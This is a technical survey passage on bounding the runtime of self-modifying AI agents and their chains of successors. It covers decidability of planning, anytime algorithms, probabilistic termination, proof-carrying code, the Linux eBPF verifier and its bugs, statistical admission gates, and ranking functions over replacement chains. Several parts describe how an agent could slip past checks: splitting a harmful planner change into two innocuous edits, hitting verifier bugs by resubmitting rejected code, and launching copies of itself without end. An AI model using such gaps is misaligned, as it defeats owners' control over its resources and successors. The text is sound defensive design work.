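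Tang and Bercher (2026), in *Symmetries and Other Variations of "End-Recursive" HTN Problems*, start from a restricted kind of HTN problem in which the initial list and every method contain at most one compound task, which must come last. Deciding whether a plan exists is then PSPACE-complete. It stays PSPACE-complete if the initial list may contain any number of compound tasks in any order, or if the compound task may come either first or last. Making both changes makes the problem undecidable. An agent that edited its own planner could make these changes in two successive versions, and checking each edit separately would show neither to be harmful.

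Giving the planner more freedom can also make the problem easier. *On the Decidability of HTN Planning with Task Insertion* proves that HTN planning becomes decidable if the planner may add actions that no method calls for.

### Numbers and hidden states

An agent that tracks money, files or tokens needs numbers as well as conditions. Malte Helmert showed in 2002 that planning with numeric variables is undecidable in general. With just two counters, a planner whose actions can add one, subtract one and test for zero can imitate any program. For example, *Planning over Integers* encodes the unsolved Collatz problem as a planning problem.

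Numeric planning can be undecidable even with very few variables. Earlier work had shown that a restricted form of it is decidable with one numeric variable and undecidable with three, or with two and a single true-or-false condition. *Simple Numeric Planning with Two Variables is Decidable* (Helal and Lakemeyer, 2025) proves that this form is still decidable with two numeric variables alone. Adding one true-or-false condition to a planner with two counters can therefore make a decidable problem undecidable.

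*On the Compilability of Bounded Numeric Planning* notes that bounding the numeric variables makes planning decidable again, at least when their values are discrete. If an agent counts its money in whole cents and can hold at most $50, that variable has 5,001 possible values, and the planner again has a finite set of states to search.

Planning is also undecidable in general when the agent cannot observe the whole state and its actions have uncertain results. Omid Madani, Steve Hanks and Anne Condon proved in 1999 that no algorithm can always decide whether some plan reaches the goal with more than a given probability when the number of steps is unlimited. Such a planner has to track how likely each state is. Even two states allow infinitely many combinations of probabilities, so the search may never repeat one.

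### What a limit on the plan's length restores

A horizon is a limit on the number of steps in a plan. With finitely many actions and observations, there are finitely many plans of at most k steps, so a search can try them all. This makes both numeric planning from a known starting point and planning under partial observation decidable. Limiting how many times the planner may split a task does the same for hierarchical planning.

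A failed search then shows only that no plan of at most 30 steps exists, and the shortest plan can be very long. Suppose 20 conditions represent the binary digits of a counter, and the available actions can only add one to it. The plan that takes the counter from all zeros to all ones has 1,048,575 actions, so a planner with a horizon of 30 would report failure on a problem that has a solution.

A loop could instead raise the horizon by one after each failure. In propositional planning it can stop at 2^n − 1, because if there is no plan within that horizon, there is no plan at all. In the undecidable kinds of planning, no algorithm can compute such a stopping point for every problem, so the loop may run forever.

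A horizon also doesn't keep the search short. With 10 possible actions at each of 30 steps, there are 10^30 possible sequences. Bylander proves that deciding whether a plan of at most k actions exists is still PSPACE-complete when k is part of the input, and *Computational Complexity of Planning* (Helmert and Röger, 2025) gives the same result for a limit on the plan's total cost. The owner therefore needs a budget for the search as well as a limit on what it may return.

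### Algorithms that can be interrupted

A budget that cuts off a search is more useful if the search can return an answer when it is stopped. An anytime algorithm can return an answer whenever it is interrupted, and the answer tends to improve with time. A contract algorithm needs to know its time limit at the start and may return nothing if interrupted earlier. A planner that first divides its time between gathering information and choosing actions is a contract algorithm.

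Stuart Russell and Shlomo Zilberstein showed in 1991 how to turn any contract algorithm into an interruptible one. The harness runs it with a limit of one minute, then two, then four, doubling each time, and keeps the best result so far. The worst moment for an interruption is just before a contract ends. If that contract has 2^m minutes, the time used so far is almost

1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^m = 2^(m+1) − 1 minutes.

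The last completed contract had 2^(m−1) minutes, which is more than a quarter of the total time elapsed. So once the first contract has ended, the result is always at least as good as a single contract would give in a quarter of the elapsed time, provided that a longer contract never gives a worse result.

Doubling is the best fixed multiplier. If each contract is r times as long as the one before, the worst ratio approaches r²/(r − 1), which is 4 for r = 2 and 4.5 for both r = 1.5 and r = 3. Zilberstein and colleagues later proved that no sequence of contracts on a single processor has a worst ratio below 4.

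The factor of 4 comes from not knowing the deadline. If the example agent ran contracts of 1, 2, 4 and 8 model calls, it would finish them after 15 calls. The next contract, of 16 calls, would finish at call 31, one past the limit of 30, so the agent would have to use the result of the 8-call contract. Because the limit is known beforehand, the harness can give the planner a single 30-call contract instead. Doubling is worthwhile when the cut-off may come early, for example when the 72-hour clock runs out during a task.

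Neither type of algorithm guarantees that the loop halts. An anytime algorithm may keep improving its answer until something external stops it, and a contract algorithm halts on time only if its code implements the contract correctly.

### Halting with probability one

A language model usually chooses each token at random from a distribution, so the same prompt may succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. If each attempt has a 25% chance of success regardless of earlier results, the chance that a loop is still running after k attempts is 0.75^k. This chance falls towards zero as k grows, but another failure is always possible. A program halts with probability one, or almost surely, if its endless runs have a total probability of zero. Finite expected time is a stronger property, which requires the average number of steps over all possible runs to be finite.

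Halting with probability one doesn't imply finite expected time. Suppose an agent starts with one job. In each round it either finishes a job or discovers another, and it stops when none remain.

| Chance of finishing a job in a round | Chance that the loop ever ends | Average number of rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 100% | 5 |
| 50% | 100% | infinite |
| 40% | 67% | infinite |

In the middle row, about 14% of runs are still going after 30 rounds, 8% after 100 and 0.8% after 10,000. The proportion approaches zero so slowly that the average number of rounds is infinite. An owner who knew only that the loop halts with probability one could not usefully estimate how many rounds it would take.

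A ranking supermartingale can prove that the average number of rounds is finite. Aleksandar Chakarov and Sriram Sankaranarayanan introduced it for programs in 2013 as the probabilistic counterpart of a ranking function. It gives every state a nonnegative value that may rise in a single round but falls by at least some fixed amount ε per round on average until the loop ends. If the value starts at V, its average total fall cannot exceed V. Each round contributes at least ε to that fall on average, so the average number of rounds is at most V/ε.

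In the first row of the table, the number of jobs falls by one with probability 0.6 and rises by one with probability 0.4, so it falls by 0.2 per round on average. One job therefore takes at most 1/0.2 = 5 rounds on average, and 10 jobs take at most 50. In the second row, the number of jobs doesn't fall on average, so it is not a ranking supermartingale.

Proving automatically that a program that makes random choices halts with probability one is harder than proving that an ordinary program halts. Benjamin Kaminski and Joost-Pieter Katoen showed in 2015 that deciding this for a single input is as hard as deciding whether an ordinary program halts on every input. Halting with probability one means that 99% of runs end within some number of rounds, 99.9% within some larger number, and so on for every percentage below 100. An analyst can check any one of these statements, but there are infinitely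 many of them.

Finite expected running time is no easier to confirm. The average running time calculated with runs cut off at some point grows as the cutoff moves later, and no finite number of these calculations shows that it will stay below some limit. Kaminski and Katoen proved that deciding whether expected time is finite for every input is strictly harder than deciding whether a program halts with probability one for every input. Their results concern programs whose probabilities are written in the code, but nobody can read a language model's chance of success from the harness.

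### Four stages and 4/δ attempts

*The 4/δ Bound* (Dantas, Cordeiro and colleagues, 2025) studies a loop in which a language model works with a program verifier. The loop has four stages: the model writes code, the code compiles, the system finds the facts about the code's loops that a proof will need, and a solver completes the proof. Each attempt at a stage succeeds with probability δ, and the loop repeats a stage until an attempt succeeds, then moves to the next.

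The paper proves that for any fixed δ above zero, the loop finishes with probability one and takes 4/δ attempts on average. The loop has four stages, and a stage with a success rate of δ takes 1/δ attempts on average. A ranking supermartingale gives the same result. Let its value be the number of stages left divided by δ. The value starts at 4/δ, and each attempt lowers it by 1/δ with probability δ, an average fall of one. If the chance of success is sometimes higher than δ, the value falls faster on average, so 4/δ is still an upper bound on the average number of attempts.

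The loop is unfinished after k attempts exactly when at most three have succeeded. For δ = 0.25 and k = 40, the chances of zero, one, two and three successes are 0.001%, 0.013%, 0.087% and 0.368%, which add up to about 0.47%. The table also shows the result for 30 attempts, the most that the example agent's limit on model calls allows for one task if each attempt takes one call.

| δ | Average attempts | Unfinished after 30 | Unfinished after 40 |
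|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 16 | 3.7% | 0.5% |
| 0.05 | 80 | 94% | 86% |

The value 4/δ bounds only the average number of attempts, though Dantas and colleagues call it a worst-case ceiling. With δ = 0.25, the bound is 16 attempts, and about 40% of runs need more.

Their formula for the chance of a long run is also wrong. It multiplies (1 − δ)^k by a constant independent of k. For δ = 0.25 and k = 40, this gives at most 0.016%, about a thirtieth of the correct figure. The formula would work for a single stage, but with four stages an unfinished run can have up to three successes anywhere among its k attempts, and the number of ways to place three of them grows roughly as the cube of k. Anyone using the formula to set a time limit would see far more unfinished runs than expected. With the correct sum, a limit of 76 attempts brings the share of unfinished runs below one in a million, if δ is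 0.25 throughout.

To test the theorem, Dantas and colleagues simulated 10,000 runs for each of nine values of δ from 0.1 to 0.9. All 90,000 runs finished, and the averages were within 1% of 4/δ. But the program drew the number of attempts for each stage from the distribution the theorem assumes, and never called a language model. The simulation therefore checks the arithmetic of the average but provides no evidence about real agents. They leave tests with real models to future work.

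### Why δ is an assumption

The ranking supermartingale argument requires every attempt to have at least probability δ of success, whatever has happened so far. The attempts need not be independent, but this condition is much stronger than an average success rate of δ.

Dantas and colleagues collect success rates from other work to show that realistic values of δ lie between 0.36 and 0.88. For example, GPT-4 repaired 54.3% of a set of security faults on its first attempt. This figure is an average over many problems, and those that remain after a failed attempt are likely to be harder. Suppose that each attempt succeeds half the time on half of the tasks and never succeeds on the rest. The average success rate is 0.25, which would give a mean of 16 attempts if it applied to every task, but half of the runs never end. This can easily happen in verification, because a faulty program has no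 proof of correctness, and a loop that never goes back to correct the program cannot succeed.

Later attempts also depend on earlier ones because the harness resends the history, and a model may repeat a wrong answer that appears there. Suppose the chance of completing a stage falls with each attempt, from 1/4 to 1/8, 1/16 and so on. About 58% of runs would then never complete the stage, so a nonzero chance of success on every attempt does not guarantee halting with probability one.

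The average number of attempts also depends on where the loop resumes after a failure. In the model of Dantas and colleagues, work that fails at the fourth stage stays there. If any failure sends it back to the first stage, as may happen when the solver finds an error in the code, the loop has to succeed four times in a row. With δ = 0.25, this raises the average from 16 attempts to 340.

Dantas and colleagues recognise that δ may drift as the context fills up. They suggest measuring the success rate over recent attempts and, if it drops below 0.3, clearing the context or increasing the randomness of the model's choices. This may well help in practice, but the measurement covers only past attempts, and neither remedy is guaranteed to restore the earlier rate.

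Self-modification makes any measured δ out of date. When the example agent rewrites its prompts or its retry procedure, the new version may have a different chance of success at every stage, and at one stage that chance may be zero. The agent's trial of 10 tasks can only estimate these chances. A counter that ends the loop at 30 calls doesn't depend on δ, which is then needed only to estimate how many tasks the agent will leave unfinished.

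### Stopping when the drafts stop changing

A loop may also end when further work no longer seems to change anything. *Semantic Early-Stopping for Iterative LLM Agent Loops* (Shrivastava, 2026) studies a loop in which a writer model drafts an answer, a critic model comments on it, and the writer revises it. The harness converts each draft into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measures the distance between successive embeddings. The loop stops when the distance is below 0.06 twice in a row. For a question about whether cypress and ajuga are both genera, the distances were 0.144, 0.027 and 0.007, so the loop stopped after the fourth draft.

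Shrivastava proves only that the loop halts within a maximum number of rounds. The proof relies on an ordinary limit on rounds, which no setting can switch off, and does not use the embeddings. An earlier version of the project claimed that each revision brings the drafts closer together by a fixed factor, which would force them to converge on a single answer. Shrivastava withdrew the claim because nobody has proved it for language models. A test suite checks the remaining claims by running the code, which is weaker evidence than a proof in Coq.

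The measured distance could not replace the counter because it is not a ranking function. It fell on average from round to round, but it fell every round in only about 5% of runs. Even a distance that always fell could settle at 0.07 and never trigger the rule.

To compare stopping rules, Shrivastava generated six rounds of drafts for each question and applied every rule to the same drafts. The 60 test questions came from HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several documents. A language model scored the answers from 0 to 1, and the six-round answers averaged 0.670.

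| When the loop stops | Average rounds | Tokens compared with six rounds | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| After six rounds | 6.0 | – | – |
| When the critic approves | 6.0 | no change | 0.000 |
| When the drafts stop changing | 3.9 | 38% fewer | −0.004 |
| Full rule, including a quality judge | 2.4 | 129% more | −0.004 |
| After three rounds | 3.0 | 53% fewer | +0.001 |
| After one round | 1.0 | 86% fewer | +0.030 |
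| At the best round, chosen by score | 2.7 | 170% more | +0.115 |

Waiting for the critic's approval saved nothing, because the loop still ran to the six-round maximum. Without that limit, it might have run much longer. The full rule stopped early but used the most tokens of any practical rule, because it called the judge after every draft.

The 38% saving was measured on these 60 questions. The difference in quality was too small to detect, but a stricter statistical test could not rule out a loss of 0.02 or more. A fixed limit of three rounds saved more tokens at about the same score, and returning the first draft used the fewest tokens and scored highest of any practical rule. Shrivastava points out that the answers in HotpotQA are short, so revision had little to improve, and that the judge was a small model whose scores varied a lot. On longer tasks, more rounds might be worth the extra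 tokens.

The last row shows the result of choosing the best draft by the scores themselves. Its large advantage suggests that many runs produced a better answer than the one they returned, but none of the practical stopping rules could identify it. An anytime planner that relies on a language model has the same difficulty, because keeping the best plan so far requires a reliable way to compare plans.

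## Checking a new version before it is installed

A successor can have a different loop, counter or planner, so a certificate for the old version does not cover it. An analyst can try to prove something about the rewriting program and every version it might produce. The owner can instead require each successor to pass a test, called an admission check, before it runs. A designer can also make the agent write its successors in a language that cannot express an endless loop.

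### Treating code as memory

Most methods for proving programs correct assume that the instructions never change. In 2007 Hongxu Cai, Zhong Shao and Alexander Vaynberg published a program logic that drops this assumption. It is a form of Hoare logic, which gives each piece of code a condition that must hold before it runs and another that holds afterwards. Cai and colleagues treat instructions as ordinary contents of memory, so the condition for a jump to address 100 must specify which instructions are stored there at that moment.

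Cai and colleagues combine this with separation logic, which divides memory into regions. If a piece of code changes only one region, everything already proved about the others remains true. For example, if an agent can rewrite its tools but not the region that holds its step counter, a proof about the counter stays valid after every edit. They proved their logic sound in Coq and used it to certify programs for two common types of processor.

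However, Touili and Ye (2019) note in *Reachability Analysis of Self Modifying Code* that the logic requires a person to annotate the program by hand with invariants, conditions that hold every time a run reaches a given point. A programmer who writes a boot loader can supply them because they know what it will write over itself, but nobody can supply them for the code that the language model will write into the example agent's successors.

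A program that writes code is easier to verify if its output follows a fixed rule. A just-in-time compiler translates a program into machine code at run time and then executes that code. Myreen proves such a compiler correct in *Verified Just-In-Time Compiler on x86*. One proof covers all the machine code the compiler will ever write, because that code is always a translation of the compiler's input. A language model's output follows no such rule, so somebody has to check each output.

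Myreen's description of the processor includes the instruction cache, which can still hold old instructions after an edit to memory. Similarly, editing a Python file doesn't change a module that the running program has already loaded, so a check of the file may not cover the code in use.

### Edits from a known list

If the possible edits are known in advance, an algorithm can do the analysis without handwritten conditions. *LTL Model Checking of Self Modifying Code* (Touili and Ye, 2019) illustrates the difficulty of analyzing such code with a short machine-code program. The two bytes at address 2, `ff 09`, mean `push 9`, which stores the number 9. Another instruction then overwrites the first byte with `0c`, which changes the instruction to `jmp 9`, a jump to address 9, where the code copies a file. An analyst who read only the original instructions would conclude that the program never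 copies the file. If the jump led back to an earlier instruction instead, the same one-byte edit could make a halting program loop forever.

Touili and Ye model such programs as self-modifying pushdown systems. An ordinary pushdown system has finitely many control points, a stack that records unfinished function calls, and rules for moving from one control point to another. The self-modifying kind also has editing rules, each of which removes one rule from the current set and adds another. A minimal agent of this kind might use four rules:

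- finish: from "done", go to "stop"
- repeat: from "done", go to "work"
- work: from "work", go to "done"
- edit: from "work", replace the finish rule with the repeat rule and go to "done"

The agent starts with every rule except the repeat rule. Without the edit, it goes from "work" to "done" to "stop". After the edit, it can only alternate between "work" and "done" forever. An analysis that ignores the edit finds that every run stops. To find the endless run, the analysis must record the current set of rules (which Touili and Ye call the phase) along with the control point and the stack.

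With n rules there are at most 2^n phases, so an analyst could translate the system into an ordinary pushdown system with a copy of each control point for each phase. For 30 rules, that means up to about a billion copies of each. Touili and Ye give algorithms that avoid the translation and can check whether a run eventually reaches a given point. This is possible despite Turing's theorem because a system with finitely many control points and one stack cannot simulate every program. Touili and Ye have applied their tool to 892 self-modifying malicious programs, to detect harmful behaviour rather than to prove halting.

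Every rule that an edit might add must be listed before the analysis begins. An agent that can only switch ten tools on and off meets this condition, since all 1,024 of its possible settings can be listed. The example agent doesn't meet it, because it writes new Python code and nobody can list all the programs it might write.

### A successor that carries its own proof

An admission check looks at one successor at a time, after the agent has written it. In 1997 Necula, in *Proof-Carrying Code*, described how a computer can safely run a program from a source it has no reason to trust. The receiver publishes a policy, for example that the program may read only certain parts of memory. The sender supplies the program together with a proof that it complies. The receiver then takes three steps:

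1. It computes a logical formula from the program's instructions. If the formula is true, the program complies with the policy.
2. It checks that the sender's proof is a valid proof of exactly this formula.
3. If the proof is valid, it runs the program with no further checks for compliance.

The sender must find the proof, which is the hard part, and supply an invariant for each loop. The receiver needs to trust only the policy, the procedure that computes the formula, and a proof checker whose core takes a couple of pages of code. If someone alters the program, the formula normally changes and the old proof fails, but if the proof still passes, the altered program also complies with the policy.

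For the example agent, the current version would be the sender, and a program outside the agent would be the receiver. *Proof-Carrying Code in the Matrix* proposes a similar arrangement for AI agents that share code with each other.

Necula's theorem guarantees that a certified program reads only permitted memory and that, if the program terminates, its final state meets a stated condition. It does not guarantee that the program terminates, so an endless loop that reads no memory would pass the check. In one application, Necula allowed only forward jumps in small programs that select network packets. Such a program cannot execute any instruction twice, so a program of 200 instructions executes at most 200.

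A more flexible solution is to put the budget into the policy. The receiver adds an imaginary clock that starts at the budget and falls by one with each unit of work, and the policy requires that the clock never fall below zero. An endless loop that does some work in each round will eventually break this rule, so no valid proof that it satisfies the policy exists.

Consider the harness with 10 jobs and three retries per job, and a budget of 40 attempts. The agent could supply the invariant that the number of retries is never negative and that

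clock ≥ 4 × jobs + retries − 3.

The right-hand side of the inequality limits this loop to 40 rounds. It starts equal to the clock and falls by at least as much as the clock does with each attempt, so the inequality always holds. While a job remains, the right-hand side is at least 1, so the clock is also at least 1 and another attempt can run.

If the next version lets a successful job add another job, the right-hand side might not decrease. The check then rejects the version unless the agent supplies a different invariant, such as one that includes a limit on added jobs.

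In 2000, Karl Crary and Stephanie Weirich built a clock of this kind into a type system. Each function's type includes a bound on its running time. The bound may depend on the function's arguments, so it can allow more time for a longer list. An algorithm can always decide whether a program fits its types. *Proof-carrying Bytecode*, by Gilmore and Prowse, applies the idea to Java. A downloaded program comes with proofs of bounds on its resource use, and the receiver refuses to run it if it doesn't conform to the receiver's policy. If a bound hasn't been proved, the receiver can have a meter check it while the program runs.

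Necula doubted that his method of finding proofs would work for programs of realistic size, and expected compilers to produce the proofs instead. Language models can now suggest invariants, much as they suggest ranking functions in RAINFALL. The sender may also change the program to make the proof easier. If the example agent cannot prove that a new loop ends, it can add a counter to the loop and resubmit the version, as long as it stays within the 30 calls allowed for writing a successor.

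### ACL2's rule for new functions

ACL2 is a theorem prover that engineers use to verify processor designs. Before it admits a recursive function (one that calls itself) to its logic, it must prove that some measure of the arguments decreases in a well-founded order with each recursive call. The measure is a ranking function for recursion. ACL2 guesses one, and the user can supply another.

The rule prevents contradictions in the logic. If ACL2 accepted the definition f(x) = f(x) + 1, subtracting f(x) from both sides would give 0 = 1, and every statement would be provable. ACL2 rejects this definition because the recursive call has the same argument as the original call, so no measure can fall. It also rejects f(x) = f(x) for the same reason, although that definition causes no contradiction.

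A new function may call itself and functions that ACL2 has already admitted. If those functions all halt and the measure falls with each recursive call, the new function halts too, and the same reasoning applies to every later addition. An agent that builds new tools out of old ones could follow this rule to ensure that every tool in its library halts.

The reasoning fails if the agent can replace a tool that other tools already use. Suppose a search tool calls a parsing tool, and the agent later rewrites the parser to call the search tool. The new parser would pass a check based on the assumption that the search tool still halts, but the two tools can now call each other forever. Python allows such a replacement because it looks up a function by name when it is called. The admission check must therefore recheck every tool that depends on the one that changed.

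ACL2's rule also guarantees only eventual halting, so it admits even the Ackermann function.

### The verifier in the Linux kernel

Linux's eBPF system lets users run small programs inside the kernel, the core of the operating system, to filter network traffic and record events. A program that hung there could freeze the machine, so a verifier checks each program before the kernel loads it, without requiring a proof from the sender. The verifier simulates the program along its possible paths and tracks the range of values that each variable may have.

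Until 2019, the Linux verifier rejected any program with a loop, so programmers had to write out each iteration. Since Linux 5.3, it accepts an ordinary loop if it can simulate the loop to its end. It simulates one iteration at a time, much as a bounded model checker copies the loop body, and rejects the program if the simulation exceeds one million instructions over all paths. A program that passes with only ordinary loops executes at most a million of its own instructions in any run. The kernel functions it calls take additional time.

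The verifier rejects many programs that do halt. A loop with five instructions and 300,000 rounds always ends, but simulating it would take 1.5 million instructions, which is over the limit. Branches use up the limit too, since 20 independent yes-or-no choices give about a million paths. The verifier skips a path if it reaches a situation that an earlier path has already covered, but this doesn't always help. The verifier may also fail to recognise a correct check on a variable's range, and programmers then have to rewrite working code until it passes.

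For longer loops, Linux 5.17 introduced the function `bpf_loop` in 2022. It runs a piece of code up to 8,388,608 times, and the verifier doesn't simulate every round. Each such loop ends, but one can contain another. Two nested loops allow about 7 × 10^13 rounds, which would take about 20 hours at a billion rounds per second. Three would take almost 19,000 years. The limit of a million simulated instructions therefore no longer limits how long a program can run.

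The verifier also has bugs. It consists of thousands of lines of C, far more than Necula's proof checker. In 2020 the security researcher Manfred Paul found that it miscalculated the range of some 32-bit values, which let a program read and write kernel memory outside its permitted area. Another bug, published in 2023, made the verifier skip paths that it had wrongly treated as already checked. Until late that year, it analysed the body of a `bpf_loop` as if it ran exactly once, so it could accept a program that broke the rules on the second iteration.

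Bugs in the checker matter more when an agent writes the programs, because an agent that keeps rewriting a rejected successor until it passes may come across one without looking for it.

### Languages in which every program halts

If the agent can write successors only in a language without endless loops, the admission check for eventual halting only has to confirm that the code is valid in that language. Starlark, a dialect of Python that Google developed for its build tool Bazel, is one example. It has no `while` loops, forbids recursion, and allows `for` loops only over finite collections. It also forbids changing a list while looping over it, which in ordinary Python can make a loop run forever, for example if each job in a list adds another job to it.

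Such a language cannot, under the usual encoding of programs, contain its own interpreter. Suppose that every program in a language T halts, that programs take and return whole numbers, and that each program also has a number that encodes its text. Suppose T contains an interpreter `eval(p, x)`, which returns whatever the program with number p returns on input x. The following argument, a diagonalization like Turing's, leads to a contradiction:

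1. Write a program d in T that takes x and returns `eval(x, x) + 1`.
2. Let e be the number of d.
3. By the definition of d, d(e) is `eval(e, e) + 1`.
4. Since e is the number of d, `eval(e, e)` is d(e). So d(e) = d(e) + 1, which is impossible.

In an ordinary language this causes no contradiction, because d runs forever on input e. In T every program halts, so T cannot contain the interpreter `eval`. But `eval` halts on every program in T, so T leaves out a useful program that halts.

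The argument requires `eval` to accept any program's number, and to accept the same number as an input. Matt Brown and Jens Palsberg showed in 2016 that a different encoding can avoid the contradiction. They built a self-interpreter for System Fω, a language in which every program halts. In their encoding, the type of a program's code depends on the program's type, and the type rules exclude the step that applies a program to its own code.

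With the usual encoding, the solution is to give the interpreter a step limit, often called fuel. `eval(p, x, k)` simulates at most k steps of p on input x and returns "out of fuel" if p hasn't finished. The interpreter always halts because k falls with every step, so T can contain it if T can express counting loops and the simulation of one step. If d returns `eval(x, x, k) + 1` for some fixed k, with "out of fuel" counting as zero, then on input e, its own code, d simulates itself. That simulation cannot finish within k steps, because d's full run includes simulating those k steps and then adding one. The interpreter therefore runs out of fuel and d returns 1, without contradiction.

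The program `run`, which contains the example agent and all its successors, is an interpreter with fuel. A version written in T could test a draft of its successor in a similar interpreter, with a fuel allowance for each test.

Halting in T doesn't imply halting within a budget. Consider a language whose only loop is "repeat x times", with x fixed when the loop starts, and this program:

```
x = 2
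repeat x times: x = 2 * x
repeat x times: x = 2 * x
repeat x times: x = 2 * x
repeat x times: x = 2 * x
```

After the first loop x is 8, after the second it is 2,048, and after the third it is a 620-digit number. The fourth loop ends only after running that 620-digit number of rounds. A successor in such a language can also start a shell command that runs a program in any other language, so tools still need their own time limits.

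### What statistical checks can establish

A sound proof-based check errs only by rejecting good versions, but a statistical check can also admit bad ones, and this risk adds up over a long series of versions. Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, calculates what is lost by keeping this risk low. In the paper, a system proposes changes to its numerical parameters. Each change is either safe or unsafe, and a gate accepts or rejects it. The false acceptance rate is the chance that the gate accepts an unsafe change. The owner sets a risk budget, which limits the sum of these rates over the series.

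The best-known figures in the paper depend on several assumptions:

- The parameters vary continuously.
- The gate uses measured features of each change, and these features overlap. Any range of values that occurs among safe changes also occurs among unsafe ones.
- The features of safe and unsafe changes follow two bell curves of equal width, whose centres are one standard deviation apart.
- These curves stay the same throughout the series.

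For a million changes and a risk budget of 1, the best gate has a false acceptance rate of one in a million for each change. Only one in a million unsafe changes lies more than 4.75 standard deviations above the centre of the unsafe curve, so the gate's threshold is at that point. The centre of the safe curve is one standard deviation closer to the threshold, so about 87 in a million safe changes lie above the threshold. Even if all the proposals were safe, the gate would accept only about 87.

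Scrivens compares this with about 500,000 for a gate that accepts only changes it can prove safe, if it accepts half of all safe changes. In Scrivens's own tests, the acceptance rate was 29% for a small neural controller and 35% for the language model GPT-2, which would give 286,000 and 352,000, still thousands of times higher than 87.

The figure of 87 depends heavily on how well the features separate safe changes from unsafe ones. The same formula gives these results for other distances between the two curves:

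| Distance in standard deviations | Safe changes accepted out of a million |
|---|---|
| 1 | 87 |
| 2 | about 2,950 |
| 3 | about 39,800 |
| 4 | about 226,000 |
| 5 | about 597,000 |

At a distance of five, the statistical gate would accept more safe changes than Scrivens assumes for the proof-based gate. A short series of changes also carries less total risk of false acceptance, but the gate can still be very strict. With 12 successors, a distance of one and a 1% false acceptance rate for each successor, it would accept about one in 11 good successors.

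The proof-based gate starts with a controller that is known to be safe by some margin, such as its distance from the nearest obstacle, and a bound on how much the controller's path can shift per unit change in its parameters. The gate divides the margin by this bound to get a radius, and accepts any parameter change smaller than that.

This gate is also a yes-or-no rule based on one feature, the size of the change. The limit does not apply to it because every change within the radius is safe, which makes the overlap assumption false for that feature. The limit applies only to rules whose features overlap, although Scrivens claims that it applies to any binary decision rule. Whether it applies depends on the information a gate uses, not on whether people call the gate a classifier or a verifier.

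*Empirical Validation of the Classification–Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates* (Scrivens, 2026) tests the two kinds of gate on changes of very different sizes, so its results are not an equal comparison. Eighteen classifiers judged random changes to a controller with 240 parameters, and each either kept accepting some unsafe changes or rejected almost everything. The proof-based gate accepted all 500 of its changes, and all were safe, but these changes were about 30 times smaller, and a gate that accepted everything would have done equally well on them. A typical change in the classifiers' test had a length of about 0.155. The proof-based gate's radius was 0.0073, so it would have rejected practically all of those changes.

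The figures of 87 and 500,000 don't apply to halting. Edits to code are discrete, and Scrivens lists discrete changes among the cases where the results may not apply. A check for a counter outside the agent's control also uses a feature without overlap, because every successor under such a counter halts. The proof-based gate doesn't apply either, since a tiny edit to code can have an unlimited effect, as when changing `k - 1` to `k + 1` turns a loop that halts into an endless one.

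The overlap problem does apply to a check that only runs the successor on sample tasks. A successor that hangs on 5% of tasks has a 60% chance of passing the example agent's trial of 10 tasks, and if it passes, its results look the same as those of a successor that never hangs.

Statistical checks are more clearly useful for judging whether a new version does its work better, which a proof of halting doesn't address. Gao, Qi and Cui (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, tested a simple gate that accepts a new version of a harness whenever it scores higher on a set of validation tasks. On average, 45.59% of the updates it accepted were inferior. Their own gate reduced this to 2.78%. It starts with an evidence score of 1 and, after each task, multiplies it by a factor that depends on how the new version did compared with the old one. The gate accepts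 the new version only if the score reaches a threshold set beforehand. If the new version is worse by more than a set tolerance, the score does not grow on average, so its chance of ever reaching a threshold of 20, for example, is at most one in 20.

The guarantee assumes a limit on the bias from reusing validation tasks. It also bounds only the expected share of bad updates among those accepted, so it allows an occasional bad one. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (2025) describes a stricter method, which divides a fixed total risk among the updates to bound the chance of ever accepting one that brings no improvement.

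Applying the stricter method to halting would take many more tokens. Suppose the example agent's owner accepts a 5% chance of ever admitting a version that hangs on 1% or more of its tasks. Dividing that 5% equally among 12 successors allows about a 0.42% chance for each. Every successor would then have to complete 546 trial tasks without hanging, instead of 10. At up to 600,000 tokens per task, testing one successor could use 327.6 million tokens, more than three times the budget for the whole run.

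## Bounding a chain of replacements

An admission check can pass every successor even if the chain of successors never ends. Suppose version i runs for exactly i steps, halts and launches version i + 1, starting with version 1. A check that each version halts would pass all of them. But the first n versions run for a total of n(n + 1)/2 steps, which is 5,050 for 100 versions and grows without limit.

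A strict time limit on each version doesn't bound the chain, because an agent can keep launching copies of itself forever. A token budget may not end the chain either, because the copies can run without making any model calls.

Adding up limits from the bottom fails here too. *FAOPs* (2026), a paper on agent workflows, gives conditions under which a workflow either finishes or reports failure within declared limits. Every loop needs a maximum number of rounds, including loops in called workflows and error-handling code. Every action needs an enforceable limit on time and cost, and no workflow may call itself, directly or through others. A compiler can then calculate the total, starting with the workflows that call no others. The chain above has no circular calls, since version 3 launches only version 4. But it also has no last version, so the compiler has no workflow to start from.

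### A measure over the whole chain

The remedy is a ranking function for the chain as a whole. For the example agent it can be the triple (successors left, tasks left, calls left), which starts at (12, 11, 30). The 11 tasks are the 10 trial tasks and the writing of a successor. Three kinds of step change the triple:

- A model call lowers the number of calls left by one.
- The end of a task lowers the number of tasks left by one and sets the calls back to 30.
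- Sending a successor to its trial lowers the number of successors left by one and sets the tasks back to 11 and the calls to 30.

Each of these steps lowers the triple in lexicographic order, so the argument for the loop with retries applies again. The number of successors left can fall at most 12 times, the number of tasks left at most 11 times between those falls, and the number of calls left at most 30 times between falls in either of the other two. Every run therefore has finitely many of these steps, and the chain halts if each step takes a limited time.

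Like the proof for `run`, this proof doesn't depend on the code of any version. It doesn't apply to the chain at the start of this section, because a launch there raises the number of steps left from 0 to i + 1 without lowering anything else.

Because the tasks and calls always go back to the same values, the triple also gives a number. The quantity

330 × successors left + 30 × (tasks left − 1) + calls left

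starts at 4,290 and falls by at least one with each model call. The run therefore makes at most 4,290 calls, or 4,260 if the last version skips the writing of a successor.

The count of remaining successors must fall with every draft, whether or not the draft passes its trial. Otherwise, the agent could write and reject drafts forever. As before, no version of the agent may be able to change the count.

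All branches also have to share one count of the replacements left. If each version may launch two successors and each successor gets its own copy of the count, a limit of 12 replacements allows up to 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^12 = 8,191 versions instead of 13.

### One limit on repairs for a whole workflow

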